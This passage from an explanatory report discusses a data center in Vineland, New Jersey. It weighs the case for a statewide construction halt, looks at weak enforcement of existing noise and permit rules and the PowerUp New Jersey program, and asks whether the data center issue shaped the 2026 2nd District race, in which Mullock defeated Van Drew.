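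His argument does not cover every cost on an electric bill. A large data center can require new local power lines and substations, which a halt would avoid. The energy law is instead supposed to make the data center pay for them. If several PJM states stopped construction at once, they could also affect capacity prices much more than New Jersey could alone.

A statewide halt, like a town ban, could still spare neighbors the noise and exhaust and protect local water. These are the strongest reasons for a halt, and Silverman's point about prices does not apply to them.

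A halt on new projects would still have done little for people in Vineland unless it also covered construction already under way. Before DataOne started its generators, New Jersey already had a nighttime noise limit and required air permits. The problem was mostly that these rules weren't enforced. More inspectors, or faster orders to shut down equipment without permits, might have helped residents more than a pause on projects elsewhere.

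### The fall and the congressional election

The press does not appear to have reported another state law on data centers between September and early December. On November 12 the Board of Public Utilities approved PowerUp New Jersey, according to the law firm of McKillop and McGowan. The program expands incentives for batteries and sets up a virtual power plant, a network of small energy devices that a utility can coordinate to support the grid. The program could help data centers pay other customers to reduce demand, as the July law allows, though it isn't specific to data centers. The board does not appear to have issued its standards for large data centers yet. The first usage reports, from data centers open for at least a year, were due in late November, so the board may not publish them until late December.

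Bayly Winder, who had organized the March rally against the data center, finished third in the June 2 Democratic primary for Vineland's congressional seat and so was not on the ballot in November. With 93 percent of the votes counted, Cape May Mayor Zack Mullock had 39.7 percent, according to Ocean City Sentinel's *Mullock wins primary, will face Van Drew in November* (2026). Tim Alexander had about 28 percent and Winder 22 percent. New Jersey Globe's *Inside the battle over data center development that's quietly reshaping N.J. politics* reported that Alexander had also spoken against the data center before Vineland's council. Alexander and Winder, the two candidates who campaigned most visibly on the issue, together won about half the vote, but people may have chosen them for other reasons.

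Mullock then defeated Jeff Van Drew, the Republican incumbent. He led 52.6 to 46.5 percent when Van Drew conceded on election night (Salant, 2026, *Democratic blue wave washes away Van Drew in 2nd District*). Van Drew had won by nearly 17 points in 2024 (Brodner, 2026, *U.S. Rep. Jeff Van Drew concedes to Democrat Zack Mullock*).

Van Drew's opponents could use the data center against him. Winder's campaign reposted an article, *The AI data center boom*, which reported that John Ruga, the head of Northeast Precast, had thanked Van Drew in early 2025 for his "critical" support for the project. Mullock had sided with residents when the state fined DataOne.

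But there is little evidence that the data center decided the race. Salant attributes the result to a national wave against Republicans and to the cost of living, and does not mention data centers. Democrats also took New Jersey's 7th District, which is far from Vineland, from a Republican that night. Data centers may have had some indirect effect, since electric bills were part of the cost of living. Nobody appears to have published a better test, which would be to check whether Van Drew lost more support in the neighborhoods around the data center than in similar places elsewhere in the district. The result is also not clear evidence of support for a moratorium, since Sherrill, who opposes one, campaigned with Mullock and helped raise $1.5 million for advertising against Van Drew.
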